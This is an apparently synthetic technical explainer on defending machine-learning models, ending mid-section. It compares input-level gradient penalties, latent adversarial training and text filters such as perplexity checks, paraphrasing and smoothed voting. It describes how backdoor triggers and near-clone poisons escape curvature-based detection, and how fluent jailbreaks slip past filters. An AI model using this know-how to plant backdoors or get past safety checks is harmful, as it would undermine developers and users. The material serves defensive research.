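# Defending AI models through their internal representations and output distributions instead of input-level regularisation, and how this might be done for sequence models

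## Where a defence can act, and what it defends against

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. The attacks work because a model learns its behaviour from data, not from rules that a programmer wrote and can check. An attacker may alter the inputs to a trained model, tamper with its training data, or query it to learn something about that data. Cryptographers can often prove that a scheme is secure under stated conditions, but *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that no comparable proofs exist for widely used learning algorithms. Most defences therefore rely on experimental evidence and may fail when someone finds a better attack.

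Many defences start from the observation that a small change to an input can cause a large change in the output. Input-level regularisation trains a model in a way that penalises this sensitivity or averages it out. It suits images well, because a small change to an image has an obvious meaning, which is a slight shift in every pixel. Other defences act on the values a model computes between input and output, on the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, or on the range of its training data. Choosing where to act is harder for sequence models, which read or write an ordered series of tokens, because words are discrete and can't be shifted slightly as pixels can.

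### From a sentence to a probability

Before a language model can continue the fragment "The ferry leaves at", a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, the units the model processes, which are usually words or parts of words. Each token is represented by its number in a fixed vocabulary, so if each word here becomes one token, the input at this stage is four whole numbers.

The model then looks up each token's vector, called its embedding, in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. The embedding is a point in a space of *d* dimensions (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). In Gaperon, a model examined in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), *d* is 4,096 and the vectors pass through 32 layers.

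Each layer updates the vector at every position by adding to it. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the update at layer ℓ is

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{FFN}}$$

The first addition comes from attention, which moves information between positions. For "leaves", attention transforms the vectors at "The", "ferry" and "leaves" and takes a weighted sum of the results, with weights that depend on how well the vectors match under matrices learned in training. The second addition comes from a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by another matrix. The vector at a position after a given layer is called a latent representation, hidden state or activation.

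With four tokens, 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, there are 524,288 of these numbers between the four input integers and the prediction. In such a model, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the vector at the last token, "at", can draw on the whole fragment. The model makes its prediction from that vector.

After the last layer the model rescales the vector (layer normalisation, LN) and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix, *W*<sub>U</sub>, which gives one score, or logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. With *z* for the list of scores, entry *i* of the vocabulary gets the probability

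$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a model's vocabulary had only three entries, "noon", "six" and "dawn", with scores of 2.89, 0 and 0, the exponentials of those scores would be about 18, 1 and 1. Dividing each by their sum would give probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. This is the model's confidence distribution for the next token.

The last step is to pick a token. *The Nature of Mathematical Modeling and Probabilistic Optimization Engineering in Generative AI* (2024) lists top-k and top-p selection among the usual rules. Both discard the less likely candidates and draw from the rest. The model then adds the chosen token to the end of the fragment and repeats the whole computation. The probability of a longer text is the product of the probabilities at each step, so five tokens at 0.90 each have a joint probability of about 0.59.

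### Four places to intervene

A defender can act on the **input**, before or at the embedding step. Vassilev and colleagues describe defences that paraphrase a user's prompt or split it into different tokens, and others that run several randomly altered copies of a prompt and combine the answers. Input-level regularisation also belongs here, although it changes the model's weights rather than the prompt. It targets the gradient of the output with respect to the embeddings, which measures how fast the output changes as an embedding moves. Ferrando and colleagues explain that interpretability researchers use the size of this gradient at a token to estimate how sensitive the prediction is to that token.

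Defences at the **internal representation** use the model's hidden states. A developer can train the model to behave well when something disturbs those states, or leave the model unchanged and monitor the states for signs of an attack. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so a disturbance at layer 10 of a 32-layer model affects the output both by staying in that total up to the unembedding matrix and by changing what layers 11 to 32 compute.

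The **output distribution** is the final set of probabilities the model computes. A developer can train the model to be more or less confident, alter the probabilities after the model has computed them, or show users fewer of them. The output distribution is not fully separate from the hidden states, which can also be converted into probabilities. *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (2024) does this with a technique called the logit lens, which takes the last position's hidden state after any layer and passes it directly through the final normalisation and unembedding. This gives a provisional distribution over next tokens at each layer, showing how the prediction forms.

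Finally, a defence can act on the **distribution of training data**, which lies off the path. The developer's choice of examples has already shaped the weights, which are fixed by the time anyone types "The ferry leaves at". Defences of this kind include removing suspect records and adding kinds of prompts that the original data lacked.

Papers in this area use "distributional" for two of these places, the confidence distribution and the data distribution. The model computes a new confidence distribution for each input, such as the 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 for the ferry. The data distribution is the population of inputs from which training examples and future prompts are drawn, and a developer usually knows it only through those samples. A model may be 99 per cent confident on every prompt in a test set even though its training data covered only a narrow part of what people will ask. Distributional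 adversarial training, which trains on many prompts sampled from a generative model of text, is named after the data distribution and does not directly target confidence.

### Measuring confidence and change

Entropy measures how evenly a probability distribution is spread. For probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ it is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{i} p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. In the ferry example, the term for "noon" is −0.90 × ln 0.90, or about 0.095, and the other two words contribute about 0.150 each, for a total of about 0.39 nats. If the model spread its probability evenly over the three words, the entropy would be ln 3, or about 1.10 nats, the maximum for three outcomes. If it put all its probability on "noon", the entropy would be zero. Low entropy therefore indicates high confidence but not correctness, since a model that gives 0.90 to the wrong departure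 time also has an entropy of 0.39 nats.

To compare two distributions one needs a different quantity. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, from *q* to *p* is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{i} p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose someone alters the prompt and the model's probabilities change from (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) to (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), so that "six" replaces "noon" as the most likely output. The entropy stays the same, but the KL divergence between the old distribution and the new one is about 2.46 nats. The order of the arguments generally matters. The divergence of the original distribution from an even spread is 0.70 nats, but it is 0.93 nats if the two are swapped.

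Defences use both KL divergence and entropy. One form of input-level regularisation penalises the KL divergence between a model's outputs for an input and for a slightly altered copy. On ordinary prompts, the KL divergence between a model's outputs before and after defensive training measures how much the training has changed its answers. Defences that deliberately make a model's predictions more or less certain use entropy.

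### What the attacker wants

The oldest of these threats is the altered input, which Vassilev and colleagues call an evasion attack. The attacker modifies an input that the model handles correctly, often so slightly that a person would not notice, until the model's prediction changes. With text, the attacker has to swap, add or remove whole tokens while keeping roughly the same meaning. A jailbreak is a related threat in which a prompt gets a model to produce content that its developers trained it to refuse. The prompt need not be a small change to an existing input. Vassilev and colleagues describe one class of jailbreak as text that lies outside the distribution of the model's safety training but inside the distribution from which it learned its abilities, so the model can process the request but does not refuse it. A defence against altered inputs should make the model give the same answer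 to every version of an input that has the same meaning. To defend against jailbreaks, the model should refuse a prohibited request however a user words it, but it should also still answer ordinary requests, since a model that refused everything would pass any jailbreak test.

Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker inserts or modifies training examples, or tampers with the weights of a model that others will download and build on. Some poisoning makes a model worse across the board, which a developer can often spot from its accuracy. A backdoor is harder to spot. It is a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, which in a language model may be a single word or phrase. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* studies a trigger of this sort in Gaperon, and treats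 the last position as the natural place to look for how it works, because only that position has access to the entire input. Without knowing the trigger, the defender wants to find the poisoned examples before training, or to determine afterwards whether a model contains a backdoor and remove it.

Membership inference is a privacy attack in which the attacker has a record, such as a patient's file, and tries to work out from the model's behaviour whether that record was in its training data. If the training data came from a study of people with a rare disease, learning that a patient's record was included reveals that the patient has the disease. *Survey* (Jegorova, Kaul and colleagues, 2021) sets out what the attacker needs, which is at least the ability to query the model and some data resembling the training set. One method compares a measure of the model's prediction, such as its confidence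 or entropy, with a threshold. It relies on the fact that training lowers the model's loss on the training records. For a classifier, the usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, so the loss is 0.11 nats if that probability is 0.90 and 0.92 nats if it is 0.40. An attacker who sets the threshold at 0.50 nats would guess that the record with the lower loss was in the training data. The defender wants the model's output on a training record to look like its output on a similar record that it never trained on.

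These threats also affect one another. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, sort attacks by whether they run from data to model or from model to data, and point out that poisoned data can make a model more vulnerable to membership inference. Testing a defence against one threat therefore doesn't show that it works against the others, and the defence may make one of them worse.

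The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the goal. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and collect outputs, while one with white-box access has the weights and can compute all half-million hidden numbers in the ferry example, along with the gradients that show how to change them. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the particular defence.

### Training against the worst case

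Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the defender's problem the form that most later work has started from:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[R_{\theta}(x,y)\big], \qquad \text{with} \quad R_{\theta}(x,y) = \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

*R* is the worst-case loss at a single example. Here *x* is an input, *y* its correct label, θ the model's weights, and *L* the loss, which is high when the model is wrong. The attacker adds the perturbation δ to the input, and *S* is the permitted set, which contains the perturbations the defender has chosen to defend against. For images, Mądry and colleagues let every pixel change by up to some fixed amount. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted perturbation that makes the loss largest. The expectation averages this worst-case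 loss over the data distribution 𝒟. The outer minimum is the defender's problem of finding the weights that minimise that average, and training a model this way is called adversarial training.

In practice, a training loop alternates between the two problems. It first alters each example using projected gradient descent, which repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and moves the result back into the permitted set if it has left it. The loop then updates the weights using the altered example and its correct label.

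Permitted changes can be tiny and still do damage because their effects add up across many inputs. Suppose a linear score has 4,096 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker moves each input by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by about 4.1, more than the 2.89 that separated "noon" from the alternatives.

Mądry and colleagues value the formula for its guarantee. If the worst-case loss is small at an input, then no perturbation in *S* fools the model there, however an attacker searches for one. But projected gradient descent finds a high point of the loss that is not provably the highest, so the loss a developer measures is only a lower bound on the true worst case. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, and supported this with experiments. The guarantee also doesn't cover attacks that the defender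 left out of *S*.

Defences that act elsewhere each change one part of this expression. Latent adversarial training adds δ to a hidden state instead of to *x*. Defences that act on the confidence distribution change *L* so that it rewards or penalises entropy. Others widen 𝒟 so that the average includes prompts that were not in the original training set.

### Why act further inside

Smoothing a model's response to its input helps only when the attack lies close to an input that the model already handles well. An image with a slightly shifted pixel meets this condition almost by definition. A jailbreak can be any text, so there may be no harmless prompt close to it. Backdoor triggers pose a similar problem, because a model can respond smoothly to small changes around every ordinary prompt and still contain a behaviour that one rare phrase sets off. Membership inference does not require the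 attacker to alter an input.

One reason to defend a model's hidden states instead of its inputs is that many different inputs may lead to the same hidden states. A forbidden request can be worded in countless ways, but to answer it, the model has to represent what the request is about in its hidden states. A defence that acts on those states would not need a list of the wordings. Hidden states are also continuous, unlike tokens, so the gradient methods that Mądry and colleagues applied to pixels apply to them directly.

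Defences that act on hidden states have several possible weaknesses. People can see whether two photographs differ only slightly, but they cannot judge a change to a hidden state by looking at it, so choosing which changes to permit is partly guesswork. Some changes to hidden states could not be produced by any text, and training against them may waste effort on attacks that cannot occur. An attacker with the weights can also target the hidden states. It is not yet settled whether hidden states offer a defender some regularity that the input lacks, and whether that regularity persists when an attacker knows the defence depends on it.

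## The case for regularising at the input

Backdoor triggers and adversarial perturbations both reach a model through its input, and both succeed only if the attacker's pattern changes the model's output. Training the model to respond less sharply to changes in its input therefore works against all such patterns, even if the developer does not know what they are.

*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) gives the fullest recent argument for regularising at the input, combining a theory of how poisoned data changes a model with experiments on image classifiers. Its plain-language summary frames the practical question as whether a developer can defend against poisoning without knowing that it is happening.

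### The gradient penalty

The simplest way to make a model less sensitive is to add its sensitivity to the quantity that training minimises:

$$J = \mathbb{E}[L] + \frac{\kappa}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_x L\|^2$$

For an image, ∇ₓ*L*, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, has one number per pixel. The penalty is the sum of the squares of those numbers, averaged over the data, and the developer chooses its strength, κ. Setting κ to zero gives ordinary training, and raising it makes the loss flatter around each example but worsens the model's fit to the data.

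Adversarial training leads to nearly the same place. Suppose the attacker may add any perturbation δ whose length is at most ε. Over a short distance the loss is close to a straight slope, and the attacker gains most by moving directly up it, so

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta) = L(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\| + O(\varepsilon^2)$$

where the last term is an error that shrinks with the square of ε. For small ε, minimising the worst case amounts to minimising the ordinary loss plus a multiple of the gradient's length. The linear score in the previous section, with its 4,096 weights of size 0.01, has a gradient of length 0.64. Moving every input by 0.1 is a perturbation of length 6.4, and 6.4 × 0.64 gives the same fall of 4.1. If training halved the weights, the attacker would get half as much from the same perturbation.

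Granziol penalises the square of the length instead of the length. The square adds up the model's sensitivity in every direction, whereas adversarial training deals with only the worst one. This sum makes it possible to work out what happens to a particular direction, such as that of a backdoor trigger.

The approximation holds only close to the example. If the loss surface is flat at the example but steep a short way off, the penalty is small even though a slightly larger perturbation would raise the loss sharply. The repeated search that Mądry and colleagues used can find these steep places. The penalty also slows training, because it requires differentiating a gradient. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) notes that researchers had already used gradient penalties to improve accuracy, interpretability and robustness, but describes this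 "double back-propagation" as requiring too much computation. It instead uses a privacy method that clips each example's effect on the weights and adds noise.

### How poisoned copies shift a prediction

Nobody can write down exactly how one poisoned image changes a deep network. Granziol therefore works with kernel ridge regression, where the calculation is possible, and treats it as an exact model of very wide neural networks. A kernel *k*(*x*, *x*′) measures the similarity of two inputs. To make a prediction for a new input, the model adds up its similarity to each of *n* training inputs, multiplied by a weight:

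$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, k(x, x_i), \qquad \alpha = (K + n\lambda I)^{-1} y$$

The matrix *K* holds the similarity between every pair of training inputs, and *y* holds their labels. The ridge parameter λ keeps the weights small, so the model doesn't match every label exactly.

Now an attacker adds *m* nearly identical examples, all close to a point ζ, and gives them the wrong label *y*<sub>t</sub>. In an image dataset, these would be pictures that carry the same trigger and the label of the attacker's target class. Later the attacker submits a new input, *x*₀, with the trigger. Granziol assumes that the cluster is tight and that, near *x*₀, the poisoned examples outweigh the clean ones.

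Since the copies are interchangeable, they all get the same weight, *a*. If *k*<sub>ζ</sub> is the similarity of a copy to itself, the equation for the weights reduces to *k*<sub>ζ</sub>*ma* + *nλa* = *y*<sub>t</sub>, which gives the cluster's total weight, *ma*. Multiplying that by *k*₀, the similarity between *x*₀ and the cluster, gives the shift in the prediction:

$$\Delta f(x_0) = k_0\, y_t\, \frac{m}{n\lambda + k_\zeta m}$$

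The first few copies each add about the same amount to the shift. Once *k*<sub>ζ</sub>*m* is much larger than *n*λ, the shift levels off at *k*₀*y*<sub>t</sub>/*k*<sub>ζ</sub>.

### Poisons that leave almost no curvature

A defender who suspects poisoning can look for it in the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. Its top eigenvector is the direction in which the loss curves most. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (Granziol and Flynn, 2025) proposed the input Hessian for diagnosing poisoned datasets and developed a theory of poisoning for linear regression.

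For a squared loss, the Hessian is the sum of two terms, ∇*f* ∇*f*ᵀ and (*f* − *y*)∇²*f*. Granziol's law for the curvature keeps only the first term, which dominates where the model fits its labels closely. That term has a single non-zero eigenvalue, equal to the squared length of the prediction's gradient:

$$\Lambda(x_0) = \|\nabla_x f(x_0)\|^2 = R\,(\Delta f)^2, \qquad R = \frac{\|\nabla_x k(x_0, \zeta)\|^2}{k_0^2}$$

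An attacker who doubles the shift by adding copies therefore quadruples the curvature. The defender can detect the poison only if this curvature exceeds the background curvature from the clean data. Whether it does depends on *R*. In a linear model, *R* is a constant of order one. Granziol's main non-linear example is the exponential kernel, *k* = exp(−*r*²/2ℓ²), where *r* is the distance between two inputs and the length scale ℓ sets how far similarity extends. For this kernel, *R* = *r*²/ℓ⁴, which goes to zero as the triggered input approaches the poisoned cluster.

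Suppose the length scale is 1, *n*λ is 10, and the attacker plants 10 copies with target label 1. Each copy has a similarity of 1 to itself, so the cluster's total weight is 10/(10 + 10), or 0.5. If the triggered input lies at distance 1 from the cluster, the similarity is 0.61, the prediction shifts by about 0.30 and the curvature is about 0.092. At distance 0.1, the similarity is 0.995, the shift is about 0.50 and the curvature is about 0.0025. The poison is then 1.6 times as strong, but its curvature is 37 times smaller. At this distance, the shift approaches 1 as copies are added, but the curvature never exceeds 0.0099, so a background of 0.01 would always hide the poison.

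Granziol calls this the near-clone regime. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) describes a constraint on attacks against image classifiers: making a poison more robust also makes it easier to detect. The near-clone regime loosens this constraint, because a near-clone poison is both stronger and harder to detect, at least for a defender who measures curvature in the input.

### Feature collapse

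Two triggered photographs of cars are not near-clones of each other, so it is not obvious that real datasets reach this regime. Granziol argues that the relevant distance is between the network's final hidden representations, often called features, and not between pixels. Earlier research had found that as a classifier approaches zero training error, its features for each class gather tightly around that class's mean, a pattern known as neural collapse. Poisoned images carry the target class's label, so training should draw their features towards the target class's mean too.

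Granziol tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a poison fraction of 1 per cent and class 0 as the target. Two plots show clean images of classes 0 and 1 and triggered images of class 1, projected onto the two directions of greatest variation. In the plot of raw pixels, the triggered images are indistinguishable from clean images of class 1. In the plot of features from just before the network's last layer, they have moved towards class 0. Across all nine non-target classes, the trigger reduces the distance between the class's mean features and those of class 0 from between 5.1 and 6.2 units to between 1.1 and 1.8. The triggered images are also more tightly packed, with 0.4 to 0.9 times the spread of clean images from the same class.

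Some distance remains, and Granziol leaves open how much it matters for the theory. The result is also a problem for a purely input-side position, because the pattern that explains the attack is visible in the features but not in the pixels. Defences that detect poisons from representations are based on the same observation.

### What the penalty does to a poison

When Granziol adds the gradient penalty to kernel regression, the equation for the weights becomes (*K* + λ*I* + κ*G*)α = *y*, where *G* collects the kernel's gradients at the training inputs. (The factor *n* that multiplied λ earlier is now part of λ.) The model's capacity is measured by its effective degrees of freedom,

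$$\mathrm{df}(\kappa) = \mathrm{tr}\big[K(K + \lambda I + \kappa G)^{-1}\big]$$

which is roughly the number of independent patterns it can fit. Granziol's theorem is that capacity falls and training error rises as κ increases. A poison is one more pattern to fit, so it loses influence, but so do legitimate patterns. This is the "safety-efficacy trade-off" of the title.

The penalty reduces capacity most for functions that change rapidly with the input. If a kernel depends only on the distance between inputs, the prediction splits into components of different frequency ω, where a higher frequency means faster change. The model retains a fraction *s*/(*s* + λ + κω²) of each component, where *s* is the kernel's strength at that frequency. With *s* = 9, λ = 1 and no penalty, it retains 0.90. Setting κ to 1 lowers this to 0.82 at frequency 1 and 0.08 at frequency 10. A backdoor that makes the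 prediction jump when a few pixels change needs high frequencies, which is a good reason to expect the penalty to hurt backdoors more than ordinary learning. In a linear model, the penalty isn't selective and has the same effect as a larger λ.

Another step in Granziol's argument seems backwards. Granziol shows that for the exponential kernel the penalty acts like an increase in the length scale ℓ. A larger ℓ makes the near-clone condition, *r* much smaller than ℓ, easier to satisfy, but Granziol concludes that it becomes harder. In the worked example, doubling the length scale to 2 at distance 1 raises the shift from 0.30 to 0.44 and cuts the curvature from 0.092 to 0.012. That calculation leaves out the clean examples, which would also have more influence at a longer length scale and might cancel the gain. Without a fuller calculation, Granziol's conclusion does not support the penalty.

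Another theorem concerns the direction of the trigger during training. For any direction *v* in input space, let *E*<sub>v</sub> be the average squared slope of the loss along it. If *v* is the trigger pattern and the loss is very sensitive to it, *E*<sub>v</sub> is large. Granziol shows that the penalty shrinks it at least as fast as

$$E_v(t) \le E_v(0)\, e^{-2\kappa\alpha t}$$

where *t* is training time and α is now a positive constant for how strongly changes in the weights affect that slope. The proof includes only the penalty's contribution to training, however. The ordinary loss acts at the same time, and it pushes the model to fit the poisoned labels. The theorem explains why a penalty should weaken a backdoor, but only experiments can show which of the two forces wins.

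### Results on image classifiers

Granziol trained 110-layer residual networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The main trigger was a small L-shape near a corner of the image. In one setting, the attacker controls the training pipeline and picks new images to poison on each pass through the data. In the other, the attacker alters a fixed set. Attack success is the share of images containing the trigger that the network assigns to the target class.

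On both datasets, attack success rose with the poison fraction and fell as κ increased, and a higher κ always reduced accuracy on clean images. Granziol plots most of these results, but one table gives exact figures for a poison fraction of 2 per cent with data augmentation. The table has no dataset label, but accuracies as high as 84 per cent suggest it is CIFAR-10, the easier of the two.

| Passes through the data | κ | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
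|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10,000 | 80.85 | 82.10 |
| 90 | 30,000 | 79.18 | 71.96 |
| 90 | 100,000 | 75.17 | 6.63 |
| 450 | 10,000 | 84.19 | 88.18 |
| 450 | 30,000 | 82.28 | 81.99 |
| 450 | 100,000 | 79.05 | 70.68 |

The third row is the best evidence for the penalty. Raising κ from 30,000 to 100,000 lowered accuracy by 4 points and cut attack success from 72 to under 7 per cent, although the developer used no information about the trigger. The table has no row for an unpenalised network, so the total loss of accuracy is hard to judge. Networks of this kind usually exceed 90 per cent on CIFAR-10, so if that is the dataset, the protected model has probably lost 15 points or more.

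Longer training recovered some of the accuracy but also brought the backdoor back. At the strongest penalty, going from 90 to 450 passes raised accuracy by 3.9 points and attack success by 64 points. The resulting model is almost identical on both measures to the one trained for 90 passes with a κ of 30,000. Longer training did give a small real gain at a κ of 30,000, where 450 passes gave 1.4 points more accuracy than 90 passes at a κ of 10,000, for the same attack success. Granziol claims "the first known neural networks which are immune to data poisoning", and recommends combining the penalty with augmentation and longer training. The figures in the table don't support the claim of immunity. Since longer training can restore the backdoor, it seems worth measuring attack success again after following this advice.

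Granziol found that data augmentation, here training on randomly cropped and mirrored images, did not stop the poison on its own. When it was combined with the penalty, the attacker had to poison a much larger share of the data. The penalty measures slopes only at training examples, so a network could be flat at a clean image and at its triggered copy but steep between them. Augmentation may help by applying the penalty at more points.

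In the experiments, as predicted, the attack began to succeed at poison fractions too low for the trigger to appear in the top eigenvector of the input Hessian, so a defender who inspected only that eigenvector could miss it. On CIFAR-10, with a fixed set of poisoned images and a κ of 10,000, the eigenvector that best matched the trigger was the third at a poison fraction of 0.8 per cent, the second at 1 per cent and the first at 2 per cent. The penalty seems to have made the remaining poison easier to see, since at 1 per cent the best overlap with the trigger was 0.94 with the penalty and 0.50 without it.

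Granziol also tried a trigger that warps the whole image too slightly for people to notice. A stronger penalty again reduced attack success more than it reduced accuracy. The warp left a grid pattern in the top eigenvector even at a poison fraction of 0.1 per cent, so it was easier to find from curvature than the more visible trigger.

The paper's conclusion does not mention latent or distributional defences, or sequence models. Its claim that "no defence can eliminate poisoning without sacrificing expressive power" would apply to them all, but the theorems concern one penalty in kernel regression and the experiments use only images. The paper leaves open whether a defence that acts somewhere other than the input must also sacrifice expressive power.

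### Input-side defences for text

The input-side argument has a direct counterpart for language models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) attributes both prompt attacks and backdoors to a model's sensitivity to small changes in its tokens. Maloyan also proves a bound on the vulnerability of systems that return a decision, such as a filter that accepts or rejects a prompt. If *R* now stands for the probability that the decision stays the same under small changes to the input, the system's vulnerability to attacks that make only such changes is at most 1 − *R*. A filter whose decision stays the same under 95 per cent of these changes therefore has a vulnerability of at most 5 per cent. Maloyan has no such proof for attacks that go beyond small changes, as many jailbreaks do.

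Tokens have no gradient, so the nearest equivalent of the gradient penalty works on their embeddings. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one such method, FreeLB, as a baseline. FreeLB takes three steps to find a harmful perturbation of the word embeddings, then trains the model on the result. The paper also lists simpler measures, including spell-checking and synonym substitution, and notes that substitution depends on knowing in advance which words an attacker might swap.

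Other defences leave the model as it is and process the prompt. A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how predictable the prompt is. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln *p* over the tokens, where *p* is the probability the language model gave to each token. If every token had a probability of 0.90, the perplexity would be 1.11, and if every token had a probability of 0.001, it would be 1,000. The filter rejects prompts above a threshold, on the assumption that attacks look like gibberish. That assumption is reasonable for strings that an automated search has assembled token by token, but a jailbreak in fluent English has ordinary perplexity. If the threshold were lowered to catch such jailbreaks, the filter would also start to reject computer code, lists of names and languages that the scoring model predicts poorly.

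In paraphrasing, another model rewrites the prompt before the main model reads it. This defence works when the attack depends on exact wording, which the rewrite destroys, and the user's request depends only on meaning. If the harm lies in what the prompt asks for, a faithful paraphrase preserves it. Some honest requests also depend on exact wording, such as a request to translate a passage or explain why a line of code fails. Developers can paraphrase training data too, but Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that one data poison survived 11 data-level defences, including one in which another model paraphrased every sample.

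Smoothing came to text from image classification, where the defender adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote over the model's answers. Applying it to text requires a replacement for the noise and a way to vote on free-text answers. SmoothLLM, described along with these difficulties in lecture notes from UC San Diego, randomly changes characters in each copy of a prompt. The vote can then be on a yes-or-no question, such as whether the model refused.

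This works if attacks are more fragile than honest requests. Suppose each altered copy of a jailbreak has a 70 per cent chance of being refused, independently of the others. With 11 copies, the chance that most are refused is 92 per cent. But voting makes the likelier outcome likelier still, even when that outcome is a successful attack. If a fluent jailbreak is robust to typing errors and each copy has only a 30 per cent chance of being refused, the chance of a majority refusing falls to 8 per cent, which is worse than running the prompt once. The defender also has to run the model 11 times for every prompt, and nearly all prompts come from honest users.

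A vote can also be taken across different models instead of across altered copies of the input. Maloyan tested attacks on language models that judge other models' answers, and found that a committee of seven varied models reduced attack success to 19.3 per cent, from 73.8 per cent for the small model Gemma-3-4B alone. In separate tests, layers of instructions and filters reduced attack success from 90 per cent to between 15 and 25 per cent. These are large reductions, but an attacker who can keep submitting prompts needs only one to succeed.

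## The case for training against changes to internal states

Filters, paraphrases and votes all work on the prompt, and an attacker has a practically endless supply of prompts. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ 20-token strings. Red-teaming, in which testers look for prompts that make a model misbehave, covers a tiny part of that space. Training the model on those prompts often corrects the failures they cause but leaves others.

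Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, propose looking for failures in a model's hidden states. They argue that a model gradually compresses its input into the concepts it uses to make a prediction, so searching an inner layer is much easier than searching the input. Perturbing that layer may set off a harmful behaviour even if nobody knows which prompt would trigger it. If the model is then trained to behave well despite the perturbation, it should also behave well on triggers that the developer never found.

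Another reason for this kind of training is the evidence that ordinary fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour more than its abilities. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers deleted some of a model's weights, or fine-tuned it on a few examples, and brought back abilities that safety training had seemed to remove. If a perturbation reactivates such an ability during training, the developer can train against it.

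Researchers had already used perturbed hidden states to protect image classifiers against small changes to pixels. Casper and colleagues wanted to protect against unforeseen failures. The perturbation stands in for any unknown input that might have a similar effect, and they do not assume that an attacker can access the hidden states.

### A training step

To write the objective, split the model at one layer. Let *f* compute the hidden states up to that layer and *g* turn them into an output. Input-level adversarial training solves

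$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i + \delta_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

and latent adversarial training (LAT) solves

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Training against changes to internal states differs from input-level adversarial training only in where the perturbation δ enters the model. The developer chooses a layer and a bound, ε. For each batch, the training loop computes the hidden states at that layer and uses projected gradient descent to find the perturbation, no larger than ε, that maximises the loss. It then holds the perturbation fixed and updates the weights before and after the layer to reduce that loss.

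Suppose the hidden state has only two values, 3 and 0.5, and the later layers score the right answer as the first value minus twice the second. The score is 2, which the logistic function converts to a probability of 0.88, for a loss of 0.13. If ε is 1, the worst perturbation subtracts 0.45 from the first value and adds 0.89 to the second. The score falls to −0.24 and the probability to 0.44, and the loss rises to 0.82. Training then updates the weights to reduce this larger loss.

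Casper and colleagues also clip each perturbed value to the range of that neuron's values on the unperturbed examples in the batch. If the largest second value in the batch were 1, clipping would reduce the perturbed value from 1.39 to 1 and the loss from 0.82 to 0.45. This keeps each neuron within a plausible range, but there may still be no text that can produce the combination of values.

### States that no input can reach

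Casper and colleagues accept the objection that some hidden states correspond to no possible input, but they treat this as an advantage. LAT can find failures that a search through inputs would miss because it searches a larger set than the real inputs.

Training against changes to hidden states could protect a model from jailbreaks that look very different from its training examples. Suppose a jailbreak *x*′ has the same number of tokens as a training example *x*, calls for the same response, and produces hidden states within ε of those for *x*. The difference between the two sets of hidden states is then one of the permitted perturbations, so the loss on *x*′ can't exceed the worst-case loss on *x*. As with input-level training, though, projected gradient descent may not find that worst case.

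This reasoning does not apply to a jailbreak whose hidden states are further than ε from those of the original harmful request. If ε is raised to include the jailbreak, a harmless request may also fall within that distance, and training the model to refuse everywhere within ε would teach it to refuse the harmless request too.

### Results on images

Casper and colleagues tested LAT on image classification, text classification and text generation. In each task they planted backdoors in a model by fine-tuning it on poisoned data, then fine-tuned it again on clean data without the triggers. In this second stage they compared LAT with input-level adversarial training and with random hidden-state perturbations of the same size as LAT's.

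They repeated the training with different values of ε, saved each model at several points, and plotted its robustness against its ordinary performance. The models that no other model beats on both measures form the Pareto frontier, and the area under the frontier summarises how good the available trade-offs are.

The image model was a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, with eight backdoors. Four were triggered by a 64-by-64-pixel patch and four by a natural feature that already appeared in some of the photographs. LAT perturbed the activations leaving the network's convolutional blocks. Casper and colleagues then tested the models on all eight backdoors and on 18 kinds of attack not used in training.

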